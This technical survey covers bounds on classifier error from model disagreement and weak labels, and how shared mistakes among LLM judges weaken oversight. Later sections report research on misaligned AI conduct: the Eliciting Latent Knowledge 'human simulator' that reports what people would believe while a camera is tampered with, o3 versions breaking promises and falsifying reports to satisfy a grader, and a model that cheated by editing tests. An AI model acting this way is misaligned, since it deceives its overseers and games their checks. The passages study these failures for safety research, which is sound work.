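*Bound to Disagree* uses disagreement in a bound that needs no assumption about calibration or the complexity of the truth. It certifies a deployed network $f$ through a surrogate $h$, a second model with a certificate of its own. An input on which $f$ errs and $h$ does not must be one on which they disagree. If they disagree on $k$ of $m$ new unlabelled inputs, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

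$$R(f)\;\le\;R(h)+B(k,m,\delta),$$

where $B(k,m,\delta)$ is the exact binomial limit for held-out tests, with disagreements in place of errors. Shared mistakes cannot escape this bound because they already count towards $R(h)$. The developer can replace $R(h)$ with its certified limit and combine the two probabilities of failure.

The surrogate's certificate can reuse the labels that trained $f$, so the only additional data needed are unlabelled. *Bound to Disagree* compares several ways of obtaining this certificate. The simplest is a held-out bound, obtained by training the surrogate on a random part of the training images and testing it on the rest. The others use PAC-Bayes, compression or Pick-To-Learn, an algorithm that builds a model from a small selection of the examples. All the limits in the table hold with 99 per cent confidence.

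| Route | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random part of the training data | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| PAC-Bayes | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Compression | 3.5% | 35.1% |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.9% | 57.1% |
| Deployed network's test error | 0.50% | 5.84% |

A bound based on the size of the network's weights needs no surrogate, but its limit on the CIFAR-10 error is about $4\times10^{21}$ per cent. The surrogate certificates are far tighter, though even the best is three times the actual error on CIFAR-10.

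More unlabelled data would not close the gap, because the inequality treats every disagreement as an error by the deployed network, even where the surrogate is wrong. The disagreement rate is at least the difference between the two error rates, so if the surrogate is the less accurate model, the right-hand side is at least $2R(h)-R(f)$. The compressed surrogate had a test error of 14.95 per cent, so the bound it gives on the deployed network's error could not fall below about 24 per cent, however many images were used. For the PAC-Bayes surrogate, with a test error of 11.33 per cent, the minimum is about 17 per cent. The method works well only if the surrogate is nearly as accurate as the deployed network, and such surrogates are hard to certify.

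Labels would have given a much tighter bound. The CIFAR-10 experiment set aside about 9,000 images to measure disagreement. If the developer had used the labels for those images and found the network wrong on 5.84 per cent of them, the exact binomial formula would have given an upper bound of about 6.5 per cent on the error rate at the same confidence. Even 70 labelled images, with four errors, would give a bound of 15.7 per cent, which is lower than the bound from any of the surrogates.

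The inequality is more useful for replacing one model with another. The disagreement term alone limits how much the error rate can rise, so the developer doesn't need a certificate for either model. *Bound to Disagree* applies this to two language models that classify product reviews as positive or negative. When their weights are rounded to 4 bits, the limit on the change in error rate is about 2 percentage points. A developer who has certified a compressed model could use the same calculation to extend the certificate to the original. With weak labels, however, the limits for both $f$ and $h$ cover only departures from the reviewer's grades.

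### How shared mistakes hide error

Developers often use one language model to check another, and treat their agreement as a sign that an answer is correct. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examine the simplest case, in which two models judge the same claims and both accept a false one. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, both accept a false claim at the rate

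$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The total cannot exceed the smaller of $p_1$ and $p_2$.

Suppose two judges screen 1,000 dangerous drafts from the medicines assistant. The first wrongly passes 100 of them and the second wrongly passes 50. Each judge's accuracy is the same in every row below, and only the overlap between their mistakes changes.

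| Correlation of mistakes | Drafts both pass | Drafts on which they disagree | Second judge's mistakes exposed by disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 140 | 45 of 50 |
| 0.25 | 21 | 108 | 29 of 50 |
| 0.69, the maximum | 50 | 50 | 0 of 50 |

The judges' average miss rate is 7.5 per cent in every row. A developer who used the disagreement rate to estimate it would get 14 per cent in the first row and 5 per cent in the last. The estimate is more accurate in the last row, where the danger is greater. If a pharmacologist reviewed every disagreement, the dangerous drafts that both judges pass would still reach users, 5 of them in the first row and 50 in the last.

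### When agreement is informative

Disagreement gives an upper limit on error if the two models' mistakes are independent given the true label. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester proved a theorem of this kind in 2001 for co-training, in which two classifiers learn from different parts of the same input. In the standard example, one classifier labels a web page using the words on the page, and the other uses the words in links to it.

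The basic argument is short for a two-way choice. Among inputs with true label $y$, let the models' error rates be $a_y$ and $b_y$. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, so independence gives

$$d_y=a_y(1-b_y)+b_y(1-a_y),\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d_y-a_y=b_y(1-2a_y).$$

If the first model is right at least half the time on each label, the difference is never negative, and that model's error rate is at most the disagreement rate. The condition has to hold for each label because two judges that call every draft safe would satisfy the independence requirement and never disagree, yet miss every dangerous draft. The 2001 theorem also allows for finite samples and covers all pairs of classifiers at once, with a penalty that grows with their description lengths.

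Three models with independent mistakes can reveal their error rates exactly. If each model's error rate is below one half and is the same for both labels, the disagreement rate between models $i$ and $j$ satisfies $1-2d_{ij}=(1-2e_i)(1-2e_j)$. Combining the three pairs gives

$$e_1=\frac12\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{(1-2d_{12})(1-2d_{13})}{1-2d_{23}}}\right).$$

If three models have error rates of 10, 5 and 20 per cent and err independently, the first and second disagree on 14 per cent of inputs, the first and third on 26 per cent, and the second and third on 23 per cent. From these disagreement rates, the formula correctly gives the first model's error rate as 10 per cent. In 2016, Steinhardt and Liang extended this approach to many classes and to other losses, such as log loss. Their method can estimate error on a distribution very different from the training distribution, as long as the required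 independence still holds.

A shared blind spot makes the formula underestimate error. Suppose all three models are wrong on one input in ten and have the same independent error rates as before on the rest. The first model's true error rate rises to 19 per cent, but all three disagreement rates fall by a tenth, so the formula gives 8.8 per cent, less than before. The developer can't detect the problem from the disagreement rates, because they still fit the formula. Models that read the same input and learned from similar text, or from the same reviewer's grades, could easily have such a blind spot.

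### Correlated errors in language models

Two studies from 2025 found that language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covers more than 350 models, reports that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60 per cent of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Kohli that a panel of nine leading models used as judges provides only about two votes' worth of independent information.

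Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. They compared pairs of models judging the same claims on five datasets, which gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. They obtained each model's verdict in two ways, from the probability it gave to answering "Yes" and from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

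For a fair comparison, the written verdicts were adjusted so that each model accepted as many claims as its probe did. Both models in a pair then accepted 13.3 per cent of the false claims according to their written verdicts, but only 9.1 per cent according to one type of probe. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, which reduced the overlap expected by chance from 9.3 to 5.4 per cent. The extra overlap from correlated errors barely changed, from 4.0 to 3.7 per cent. Disagreement exposed only about 40 per cent of the more accurate probe's mistakes.

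Choosing models from different families made little difference to how often both models accepted a false claim. With the same type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type of probe, this rate was slightly higher across families, at 8.9 per cent compared with 8.4. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so the average is a poor guide to the two models a developer plans to use.

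Some shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues present each model with a claim and its opposite, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. The frequency of such cases is a lower limit on the rate of shared error, because the test misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. On three of the datasets, after the adjustment for how often models say yes, 8 to 37 per cent of the claims that typical pairs both accepted were false, but the contradictions gave a lower limit of only 2 to 11 per cent.

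Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without labels or further assumptions, comparing two models' answers cannot give a useful upper limit on their shared error. The false share of the claims that both models accept could always be as high as 100 per cent, because the claims come in pairs and swapping which one is true changes none of the models' answers. Estimators that assume the models err independently can underestimate shared error. On film reviews, a standard method that Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979 underestimated the measured rate for most pairs of models.

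Labels can help find errors that both models make. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to rank the claims that both models accepted by how likely they were to be false. Within a dataset, it ranked a random false claim above a random true one 82 per cent of the time, but on datasets it had not seen, it did so only 64 to 66 per cent of the time. Probes trained only to recognize true claims did better within a dataset, at 90 per cent. The most effective remedy for shared mistakes was a more accurate reader, but a developer with only a weak supervisor does not have one.

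## What weak labels can and cannot reveal about true error

A held-out, PAC-Bayes or compression bound computed from weak labels alone limits only how often the student disagrees with those labels. Bounding the student's true error also requires the supervisor's error rate, and the resulting bound is often loose.

### Adding the supervisor's errors to the student's departures

Let $e_w$ be the weak supervisor's error rate, $R(h)$ the student's, and $d$ the rate at which the student disagrees with the weak labels on new inputs. Disagreement rates behave like distances, and an error rate is the rate of disagreement with the truth, so the triangle inequality gives

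$$|e_w-d| \;\le\; R(h) \;\le\; e_w+d.$$

Suppose the reviewer is wrong about 20 per cent of drafts and the medicines assistant departs from 15 per cent of the reviewer's grades. The assistant's error rate could then be anything from 5 to 35 per cent. On a two-way choice, the formula that linked two models' errors to their disagreement rate is equivalent to

$$R(h)=e_w+d-2c,$$

where $c$ is the fraction of drafts on which the assistant corrects the reviewer. Out of 1,000 drafts, the reviewer misgrades 200 and the assistant departs from 150 grades. If all 150 departures are corrections, 50 errors remain. If none are, the assistant repeats the reviewer's 200 mistakes and adds 150 of its own.

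Collecting more grades hardly helps, because they determine the disagreement rate $d$ but not $c$. With 1,500 disagreements in 10,000 held-out grades, the exact binomial upper bound on $d$ is 15.6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Sampling error therefore adds only 0.6 points to a range already 30 points wide.

The upper limit, $e_w+d$, is never lower than the supervisor's own error rate. It also rises each time the model disagrees with the supervisor, even when the model is correcting a mistake. In the table below, the reviewer's error rate is always 20 per cent.

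| Assistant | Disagreement with the reviewer | True error | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every grade | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Corrects three quarters of the mistakes and adds none | 15% | 5% | 35% |
| Repeats every mistake and adds more | 15% | 35% | 35% |
| Is always right | 20% | 0% | 40% |

The flawless assistant has the loosest limit, so a developer who chose the assistant with the tightest limit would pick the one that copies every mistake. Some theorems subtract the student's misfit (its measured difference from the weak labels after training) instead of adding it, but they rely on assumptions about how the student's possible answers relate to the truth.

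### Random and systematic mistakes

The triangle inequality allows for the worst possible arrangement of mistakes. A developer can bound true error much more tightly if the labeling mistakes are random. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan et al., 2013) studies labels that flip independently, with a probability that depends only on the true class. A reviewer who sometimes pressed the wrong button, regardless of what the draft contained, would make such mistakes.

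Let $\rho_y$ be the probability that a label $y$ flips to the other label, $\bar y$. If the developer knows both flip rates and they add up to less than 1, the following loss can replace the ordinary one:

$$\tilde\ell(h(x),y)=\frac{(1-\rho_{\bar y})\,\ell(h(x),y)-\rho_y\,\ell(h(x),\bar y)}{1-\rho_y-\rho_{\bar y}}.$$

Its average over the random flips equals the loss on the true label, so the average over a weakly labelled sample is an unbiased estimate of true risk. If both labels flip at the same rate $\rho$, the 0-1 version reduces to

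$$R(h)=\frac{d-\rho}{1-2\rho}.$$

If a reviewer's grades are wrong at random 20 per cent of the time, an assistant that disagrees with 26 per cent of them therefore has a true error rate of 10 per cent. The corrected loss has a range of width $1/(1-2\rho)$, which widens Hoeffding's margin by the same factor. With 10,000 held-out grades, the margin grows from 1.22 to 2.04 percentage points, and the developer can certify a true error rate of at most about 12 per cent from weak labels alone. At a flip rate of 40 per cent, the same precision would take 25 times as many labels as with no flips. Natarajan and colleagues also showed that learning can succeed at that rate, with their methods achieving over 88 per cent accuracy on a synthetic dataset with 40 per cent of the labels corrupted.

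The correction is sensitive to the flip rate. If the reviewer's flip rate were actually 15 per cent instead of 20, the same disagreement of 26 per cent would imply a true error of 15.7 per cent. *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (2019) proves a lower limit on error with two parts, one from having to estimate the flip rates and one that would remain with clean labels.

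The developer can sometimes tell that the reviewer's mistakes are not random. If the reviewer gave the wrong grade at random 20 per cent of the time, whatever the correct grade, even a perfect assistant would disagree with 20 per cent of new grades, and any error of its own would increase the disagreement. The 15 per cent disagreement in the first example therefore rules out this kind of noise, and the assistant must have learned to predict some of the reviewer's mistakes.

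Label mistakes that depend on the input do not always harm learning. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) considers labels that are flipped with a probability $\rho(x)$ that varies by input. If $\rho(x)$ is the same for both labels and below one half on every input, minimizing error on the corrupted labels also minimizes true error. But certifying a model requires calculating its true error, which means dividing by $1-2\rho(x)$ on each input, and nobody knows $\rho(x)$ for each input.

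No adjustment to the loss can correct a systematic mistake, because the grades lack the information needed to correct it. If the reviewer passes every draft that combines two particular drugs, such a draft gets the same grade whether the combination is safe or dangerous.

### Several weak sources

The developer might add other cheap sources of labels, such as a keyword rule or a second language model. *Weak Supervision Performance Evaluation via Partial Identification* (Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues, 2023) calculates what such sources reveal about a classifier's accuracy when there are no true labels.

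Let $Z$ be the combined verdicts of all the sources on one input. The developer can observe how $Z$ relates to the classifier's answers, and a second statistical model, the label model, estimates how likely each label is to be true given $Z$. Many joint distributions of inputs, verdicts and true labels fit both the observed relationship and the label model's estimates. The classifier's lowest and highest accuracy among these distributions are called Fréchet bounds, which Maia Polo and colleagues compute by convex optimization.

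On a two-way choice the bounds have a simple form. Among drafts with the same verdicts, let $a$ be the fraction that the assistant calls safe and $b$ the fraction that really are safe. Then

$$|a+b-1|\;\le\;\text{accuracy}\;\le\;1-|a-b|.$$

Suppose the reviewer is the only source, each grade is right 80 per cent of the time, and the assistant agrees with each grade 85 per cent of the time. The assistant's accuracy then lies between 65 and 95 per cent, the same range the triangle inequality gives. The width of the range is twice the smallest of $a$, $1-a$, $b$ and $1-b$, so the range is narrow only where the sources nearly determine either the truth or the assistant's answer.

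On AG News, which has news stories in four classes, the method put a classifier's accuracy between 42 and 90 per cent, and its test accuracy was 76 per cent. On SemEval, with nine classes, the range was 36 to 70 per cent and the test accuracy was 56 per cent. Some two-class tasks had much narrower ranges, including detecting spam in YouTube comments. But when the only sources for that task were three differently worded prompts to one Llama 2 model, the bounds were uninformative. Adding five of the benchmark's most accurate sources narrowed the range, but adding random labels did not. The researchers needed true labels to identify the most accurate sources.

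These bounds depend on the accuracy of the label model, which in the experiments was also given the true class proportions. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that an error of $\delta$ in the label model moves each bound by at most $C\delta$, but the theorem gives no value for the constant $C$. A label model fitted without true labels infers reliability from agreement, so shared errors also distort its estimates. If it estimated the reviewer's accuracy at 90 per cent instead of 80, the range for the assistant's error would shrink from 5–35 per cent to 5–25 per cent and might exclude the true value.

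### Two truths behind the same labels

Suppose one draft in ten combines the two drugs, and the reviewer passes every one of those drafts. These grades are all right if the combination is harmless and all wrong if it is dangerous. The grades are the same in either case, so no analysis of them can show the developer whether the combination is dangerous.

In general, suppose that two candidate truths, $f_1$ and $f_2$, differ on a fraction $D$ of inputs, and that the weak labels have the same distribution under both.

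1. Let $h$ be any model that a learner might produce. On each input where $f_1$ and $f_2$ differ, $h$ matches at most one of them. Its error rates under the two truths therefore add up to at least $D$.
2. The training sample has the same distribution under both truths, so the learner produces the same models with the same probabilities. Its two expected error rates also add up to at least $D$.
3. The larger of two numbers that add up to at least $D$ is at least $D/2$.

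The argument does not depend on the number of labels, so the floor of $D/2$ holds at any sample size. No higher floor is possible for two candidates, because a learner that ignores the data and picks $f_1$ or $f_2 $ by tossing a fair coin has an expected error of exactly $D/2$ whichever is true. In the drug example, every learner has an expected error of at least 5 per cent in at least one of the two worlds.

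An assistant that copies the reviewer has an error rate of 0 in the first world and 10 per cent in the second, but any upper limit on that rate calculated from the grades has the same distribution in both. For a certificate to be valid at 95 per cent confidence in the second world, its limit must be at least 10 per cent in at least 95 per cent of samples. The limit will then be that high equally often in the first world, where the assistant makes no errors.

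If the labels differ slightly between the two worlds, a method due to the statistician Lucien Le Cam gives a weaker floor:

$$\max_{j}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_j(\hat h)\big]\;\ge\;\frac{D}{2}\Big(1-\mathrm{TV}\big(P_1^{m},P_2^{m}\big)\Big).$$

$R_j$ is the error rate under truth $j$, and the total variation distance, TV, measures how well $m$ labelled examples can distinguish the two worlds. Suppose that in the dangerous world the reviewer catches 1 per cent of the drafts with this combination. Each new grade then has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing the danger, and the floor becomes $0.05\times0.999^m$, which falls to 1.8 per cent after 1,000 grades and almost to zero after 10,000. Even a signal this rare is enough if the developer knows how to interpret it. The floor stays at 5 per cent only if there is no signal at all.

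Research on label noise has produced similar lower bounds on error. *Label Noise* (2024) proves that if the labels carry too little signal on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs, any learner choosing among $K$ classes has a worst-case error of at least $(1-1/K)\epsilon$, or $\epsilon/2$ for two classes. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, derive a lower bound proportional to the average noise rate. They conclude that learning from noisy samples is impossible without clean samples or strong assumptions about the data.

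### Measuring the floor for an ambiguous instruction

Applying the two-truth argument requires a list of candidate truths. *NL-PAC* (Anahtarci, 2026) derives such a list from a language model's uncertainty. The model labels data by following a written instruction that has more than one reading. For example, an instruction to mark comments as toxic or safe may leave open whether sarcasm counts as toxic. The labels do not depend on which reading the instruction's writer intended, so collecting more labels cannot reveal the intended reading.

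A label counts as admissible for an input if the model gives it a probability of at least $\tau$. Every way of choosing one admissible label for each input is a candidate truth. The diameter of this class is the largest disagreement rate between any two candidates, and it equals $D^\star$, the fraction of inputs with at least two admissible labels. By the two-truth argument, every learner has a worst-case error of at least half the diameter. If $k(x)$ labels are admissible for input $x$, the exact worst-case error of the best learner is

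$$V^\star=\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\frac{1}{k(x)}\Big],$$

and a learner can achieve it by guessing uniformly among the admissible labels. This equals $D^\star/2$ when no input has more than two.

Estimating $D^\star$ takes only unlabelled inputs. If $\hat D$ is the observed fraction among $N$ inputs, Hoeffding's inequality gives a floor of

$$\frac12\left(\hat D-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\right)$$

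with probability at least $1-\delta$, or zero if the expression is negative. Anahtarci tested this on Qwen 2.5, an open model with 3 billion parameters, using 100 artificial borderline cases for content moderation. With $\tau=0.2$, both labels were admissible in 29 cases. At 90 per cent confidence the formula gives a floor of $(0.29-0.122)/2$, or 8.4 per cent. The floor depends heavily on the threshold, falling from 16.4 per cent at $\tau=0.1$ to zero at $\tau=0.4$.

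Several checks limit what this result means:

- Two control tasks with exact rules had a floor of zero, as they should.
- A paraphrase of the moderation prompt also had a floor of zero, but only because the model put nearly all its probability on one label. The task was no less ambiguous.
- The floor did not carry over to two coherent policies, a narrow one against explicit abuse and a broader one that also covered veiled harassment. On new cases, the policies chose labels outside the admissible set 24 and 36 per cent of the time. The best limit on the difference between the two floors was 49 points, which is almost vacuous.
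- When the audit drew three answers per case instead of reading the model's probabilities, the floor was always zero. A positive one would have needed about 877 answers per case.

The floor is a lower limit on worst-case error, so it can rule out some safety certificates but cannot provide one. It also leaves out the mistakes that matter most to the medicines assistant's developer. If the reviewer is a model and assigns 99 per cent probability to "safe" for a dangerous draft, only one label is admissible, and the draft adds nothing to the floor.

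### Feedback with limited capacity

*The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) derives a floor from how much information human feedback can carry. A person has some target in mind, forms a judgment about it, and expresses that judgment as feedback. Each step can lose information. The capacity $C$ is the most that the feedback can reveal about the target, given the context.

The lower bound assumes $M$ equally likely targets, each with its own suitable action. The loss from that action is at most $\varepsilon$, and the loss from any action suited to a different target is at least $\varepsilon+\Delta$. Fano's inequality, a standard result that limits how reliably anyone can identify a message from partial information, then gives

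$$R\;\ge\;(\varepsilon+\Delta)\left(1-\frac{C+\log 2}{\log M}\right),$$

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. With 1,024 targets, 0-1 loss and 3 bits of feedback, the floor is $1-(3+1)/10$, or 60 per cent.

The floor does not depend on the size of the training set, and Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot bring the error below it. This holds in the theorem's model, where every decision has a new target and the learner sees only one piece of feedback about it. If many labels concern the same fixed truth, their information can add up, as it does when labels are flipped at random. The two-truth argument is therefore more useful for the drug example, because it shows which information stays missing however many labels the developer collects.

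Cao pairs the floor with a PAC-Bayes upper bound and shows that the expected KL term is at most $mC$ plus further terms, where $C$ is the capacity. Dividing by $2m$ and taking the square root leaves a contribution of $\sqrt{C/2}$ from the capacity at any sample size. If the capacity is 3 bits (2.1 nats), this is more than 1, so the limit on the KL term does not make the bound informative. Moreover, the upper bound covers true risk only if the training data come from the same mixture of targets and the developer can calculate a suitable loss from the feedback. The corrected loss for random flips is suitable, but calculating it requires knowing how the feedback relates to the truth.

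### Truthful answers and predicted grades

A student might learn to report either of the two candidate truths. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an AI that protects a diamond in a vault. One part predicts what a camera will show after a sequence of actions. Another part, the reporter, answers people's questions about what is happening, and people train it by grading its answers. Some action sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, so that everything still looked fine to the people watching.

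*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* contrasts two reporters, which are models trained to answer questions about whether an AI has kept a diamond safe. The direct translator answers from the AI's own information about the diamond. The human simulator gives the answer a person would reach from the video and the AI's actions. Both reporters give the same answers in situations that people understand, so they have the same training loss. They differ when a plan is too complicated for people to follow, which is when an honest report is most useful.

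Mistakes in the training labels break the tie in favour of the human simulator, because only the simulator reproduces them. The first and last rows of the table above show the same problem for the medicines assistant. An assistant that predicts the reviewer's grades perfectly has a disagreement rate of zero and a true error rate of 20 per cent. One that always tells the truth disagrees with 20 per cent of the grades, so training on those grades would penalize it.

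Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work even in the worst case. They do not claim that training will usually produce a human simulator, and they consider it plausible that translating what the AI already represents is the most natural way to answer. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers respond more to the AI's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses that state as a source of random numbers for choosing among stories consistent with what people can see, so its answers vary with the state without being any more truthful.

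### Evidence that training can favor the grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model follow its grader instead of its developers. These behaviors are indistinguishable as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers made models falsely believe that the grader's rewards conflicted with the developers' wishes. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

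They fine-tuned two copies of each version on synthetic documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a programming task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

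| Version of o3 | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 points. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. The researchers also tested models at four stages of training using neutral preferences about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the models increasingly followed the grader over users, company leaders and a fictional European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

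They tested the method on a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained this version on programming tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

The evidence for a trend during training comes from a single run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the increase was small or uncertain on some of them. Fine-tuning on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues' result still shows that training can make a model's honesty depend heavily on what it believes the grader rewards. It does not show that o3 became a human simulator, because they measured actions, not the truthfulness of answers to questions.

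The same approach could reveal whether the medicines assistant follows the reviewer's preferences, but it would not give an error rate. To measure how often the assistant repeats the reviewer's mistakes, the developer needs trusted labels for some drafts that the reviewer misgraded.

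## When a student provably outperforms its weak supervisor

The triangle inequality covers the worst case, in which a student repeats all of its supervisor's mistakes and adds more. Real students often correct some of those mistakes, and since 2024 several theorems have given conditions under which they must. These theorems bound the student's error by subtracting its disagreement with the supervisor from the supervisor's error, instead of adding it. A developer could therefore use them to certify that a student is better than its supervisor, if the developer could check their conditions.

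### The 2023 experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models at OpenAI as stand-ins for human supervisors. For each task they made three training runs:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels and used its predictions on fresh examples as weak labels.
2. They fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those weak labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on true labels, to estimate the best it could do.

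The performance gap recovered compares the three accuracies:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 70 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

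| Task | Gap recovered by plain fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs of similar size |
| Predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

Recovery was lowest on the task closest to how developers train assistants. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues got much better results by adding a loss term that rewards the student for confident answers, even when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised median recovery from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent, though it did not help on every dataset.

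After plain fine-tuning, students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more often than the supervisors were right, which is possible only if the students copied some mistakes. If a supervisor is right 80 per cent of the time and the student agrees with it 90 per cent of the time, the student must repeat at least half of the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes. But when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often peaked and then fell before the end of the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the peak would have recovered another 15 points of the gap, but finding the peak requires true labels.

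Burns and colleagues give two reasons the experiment may be too easy. The students' pretraining text already contained human-level answers to such tasks, and the students may not have already had a representation of a small model's mistakes. A future model will probably have a very good representation of how people judge, which would make a human supervisor's mistakes easier to copy.

### Recovery in 2026

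By June 2026, students trained on selected weak labels could match students trained on true labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activations whether each weak label was correct. They then trained the student only on the labels that the network scored as most likely to be correct. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last three columns each use the same number of training examples.

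| Student and task | Supervisor | Student before training | Random weak labels | Selected weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters, general knowledge | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| OLMo2, 13 billion, general knowledge | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| OLMo2, 7 billion, chess | 28.5 | 0 | 37.0 | 41.2 | 52.9 |

Their recovery figures are not comparable with those from 2023, because they measure improvement over the untrained student rather than over the supervisor. With random weak labels, the OLMo2 student in the second row recovered 12 per cent by their measure but 83 per cent by the 2023 one, because it was already far better than its supervisor before training. On chess, the new measure gives the higher figure, with selected labels recovering 78 per cent compared with 52 per cent by the old one. By either measure, selection closed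 nearly the whole gap on general knowledge. On competition mathematics, students recovered over 90 per cent of the gain from true labels even though their supervisor solved only about 4 per cent of the problems.

The selecting network needs trusted labels of its own. For general knowledge, these came from a different test in the same multiple-choice format, and the method worked less well when the format changed. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also show how to choose a cut-off score using a small labelled sample from the target task and Hoeffding's inequality. With a target of at most 10 per cent wrong labels, they kept 16 per cent of the pool. In this demonstration, they did not correct for trying many cut-offs. Even with the correction, the bound would limit only the share of selected labels that are wrong. The student also has to answer the questions that the selection left out, which tended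 to be harder in chess.

### Why a theorem can subtract disagreement

The first theorem of this kind is about numerical predictions. Suppose the reviewer gives each of the medicines assistant's drafts a harm score between 0 and 1. Let $f$ be the true score, $g$ the reviewer's score and $s$ the assistant's score, and write $\|f-g\|^2$ for the average squared difference between two scores over all drafts. The misfit is $M=\|s-g\|^2$.

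Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that

$$\|s-f\|^2\;\le\;\|g-f\|^2-M$$

under three assumptions:

- The set $V$ of scoring functions that the student can learn is convex, so that any weighted average of two functions in $V$ is also in $V$. This holds if training adjusts only a final linear layer.
- The truth $f$ belongs to $V$, which theorists call realizability.
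- Training finds the function in $V$ closest to the reviewer's scores.

The theorem assumes nothing about the reviewer's mistakes. Its proof is the argument behind Pythagoras' theorem:

1. For any $t$ between 0 and 1, the function $s+t(f-s)$ lies on the line from the student to the truth. By the first two assumptions it belongs to $V$.
2. Since $s$ is the closest function to $g$ in $V$, moving along this line cannot reduce the distance to $g$. Expanding the square gives $t^2\|f-s\|^2-2t\,\mathbb{E}[(f-s)(g-s)]\ge 0$.
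3. Dividing by $t$ and letting it shrink to zero shows that $\mathbb{E}[(f-s)(g-s)]\le 0$. The angle at $s$ is therefore at least a right angle.
4. Expanding $\|g-f\|^2$ around $s$ gives $\|g-s\|^2+\|s-f\|^2-2\,\mathbb{E}[(f-s)(g-s)]$, which is at least $M+\|s-f\|^2$.

If the reviewer's squared error is 0.10 and the misfit between the reviewer's and the assistant's scores is 0.04, the theorem limits the assistant's error to at most 0.06. The triangle inequality, applied to the square roots of these numbers, gives a looser limit of $(\sqrt{0.10}+\sqrt{0.04})^2$, or about 0.27, because it also covers cases where the assistant's scores are further from the truth than the reviewer's. The theorem excludes those cases by assuming that the assistant's scores are the nearest point to the reviewer's scores in a convex set that contains the truth.

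For example, suppose half the drafts concern ordinary tablets and half concern slow-release ones. The assistant's internal representation does not distinguish them, so it has to give both the same score. If the true score is 0.6 for both, three different reviewers would have the following effects.

| Reviewer's scores, ordinary and slow-release | Reviewer's error | Misfit | Assistant's score | Assistant's error |
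|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0 |

The assistant removes the part of the reviewer's error that it cannot represent and copies the rest. A student flexible enough to represent every mistake would have no misfit, so its gain would not be guaranteed. The theorem guarantees a gain only when the student can learn the truth but not the supervisor's mistakes. If a reviewer always overlooks one drug interaction, a capable student could easily learn that mistake because it follows a simple rule.

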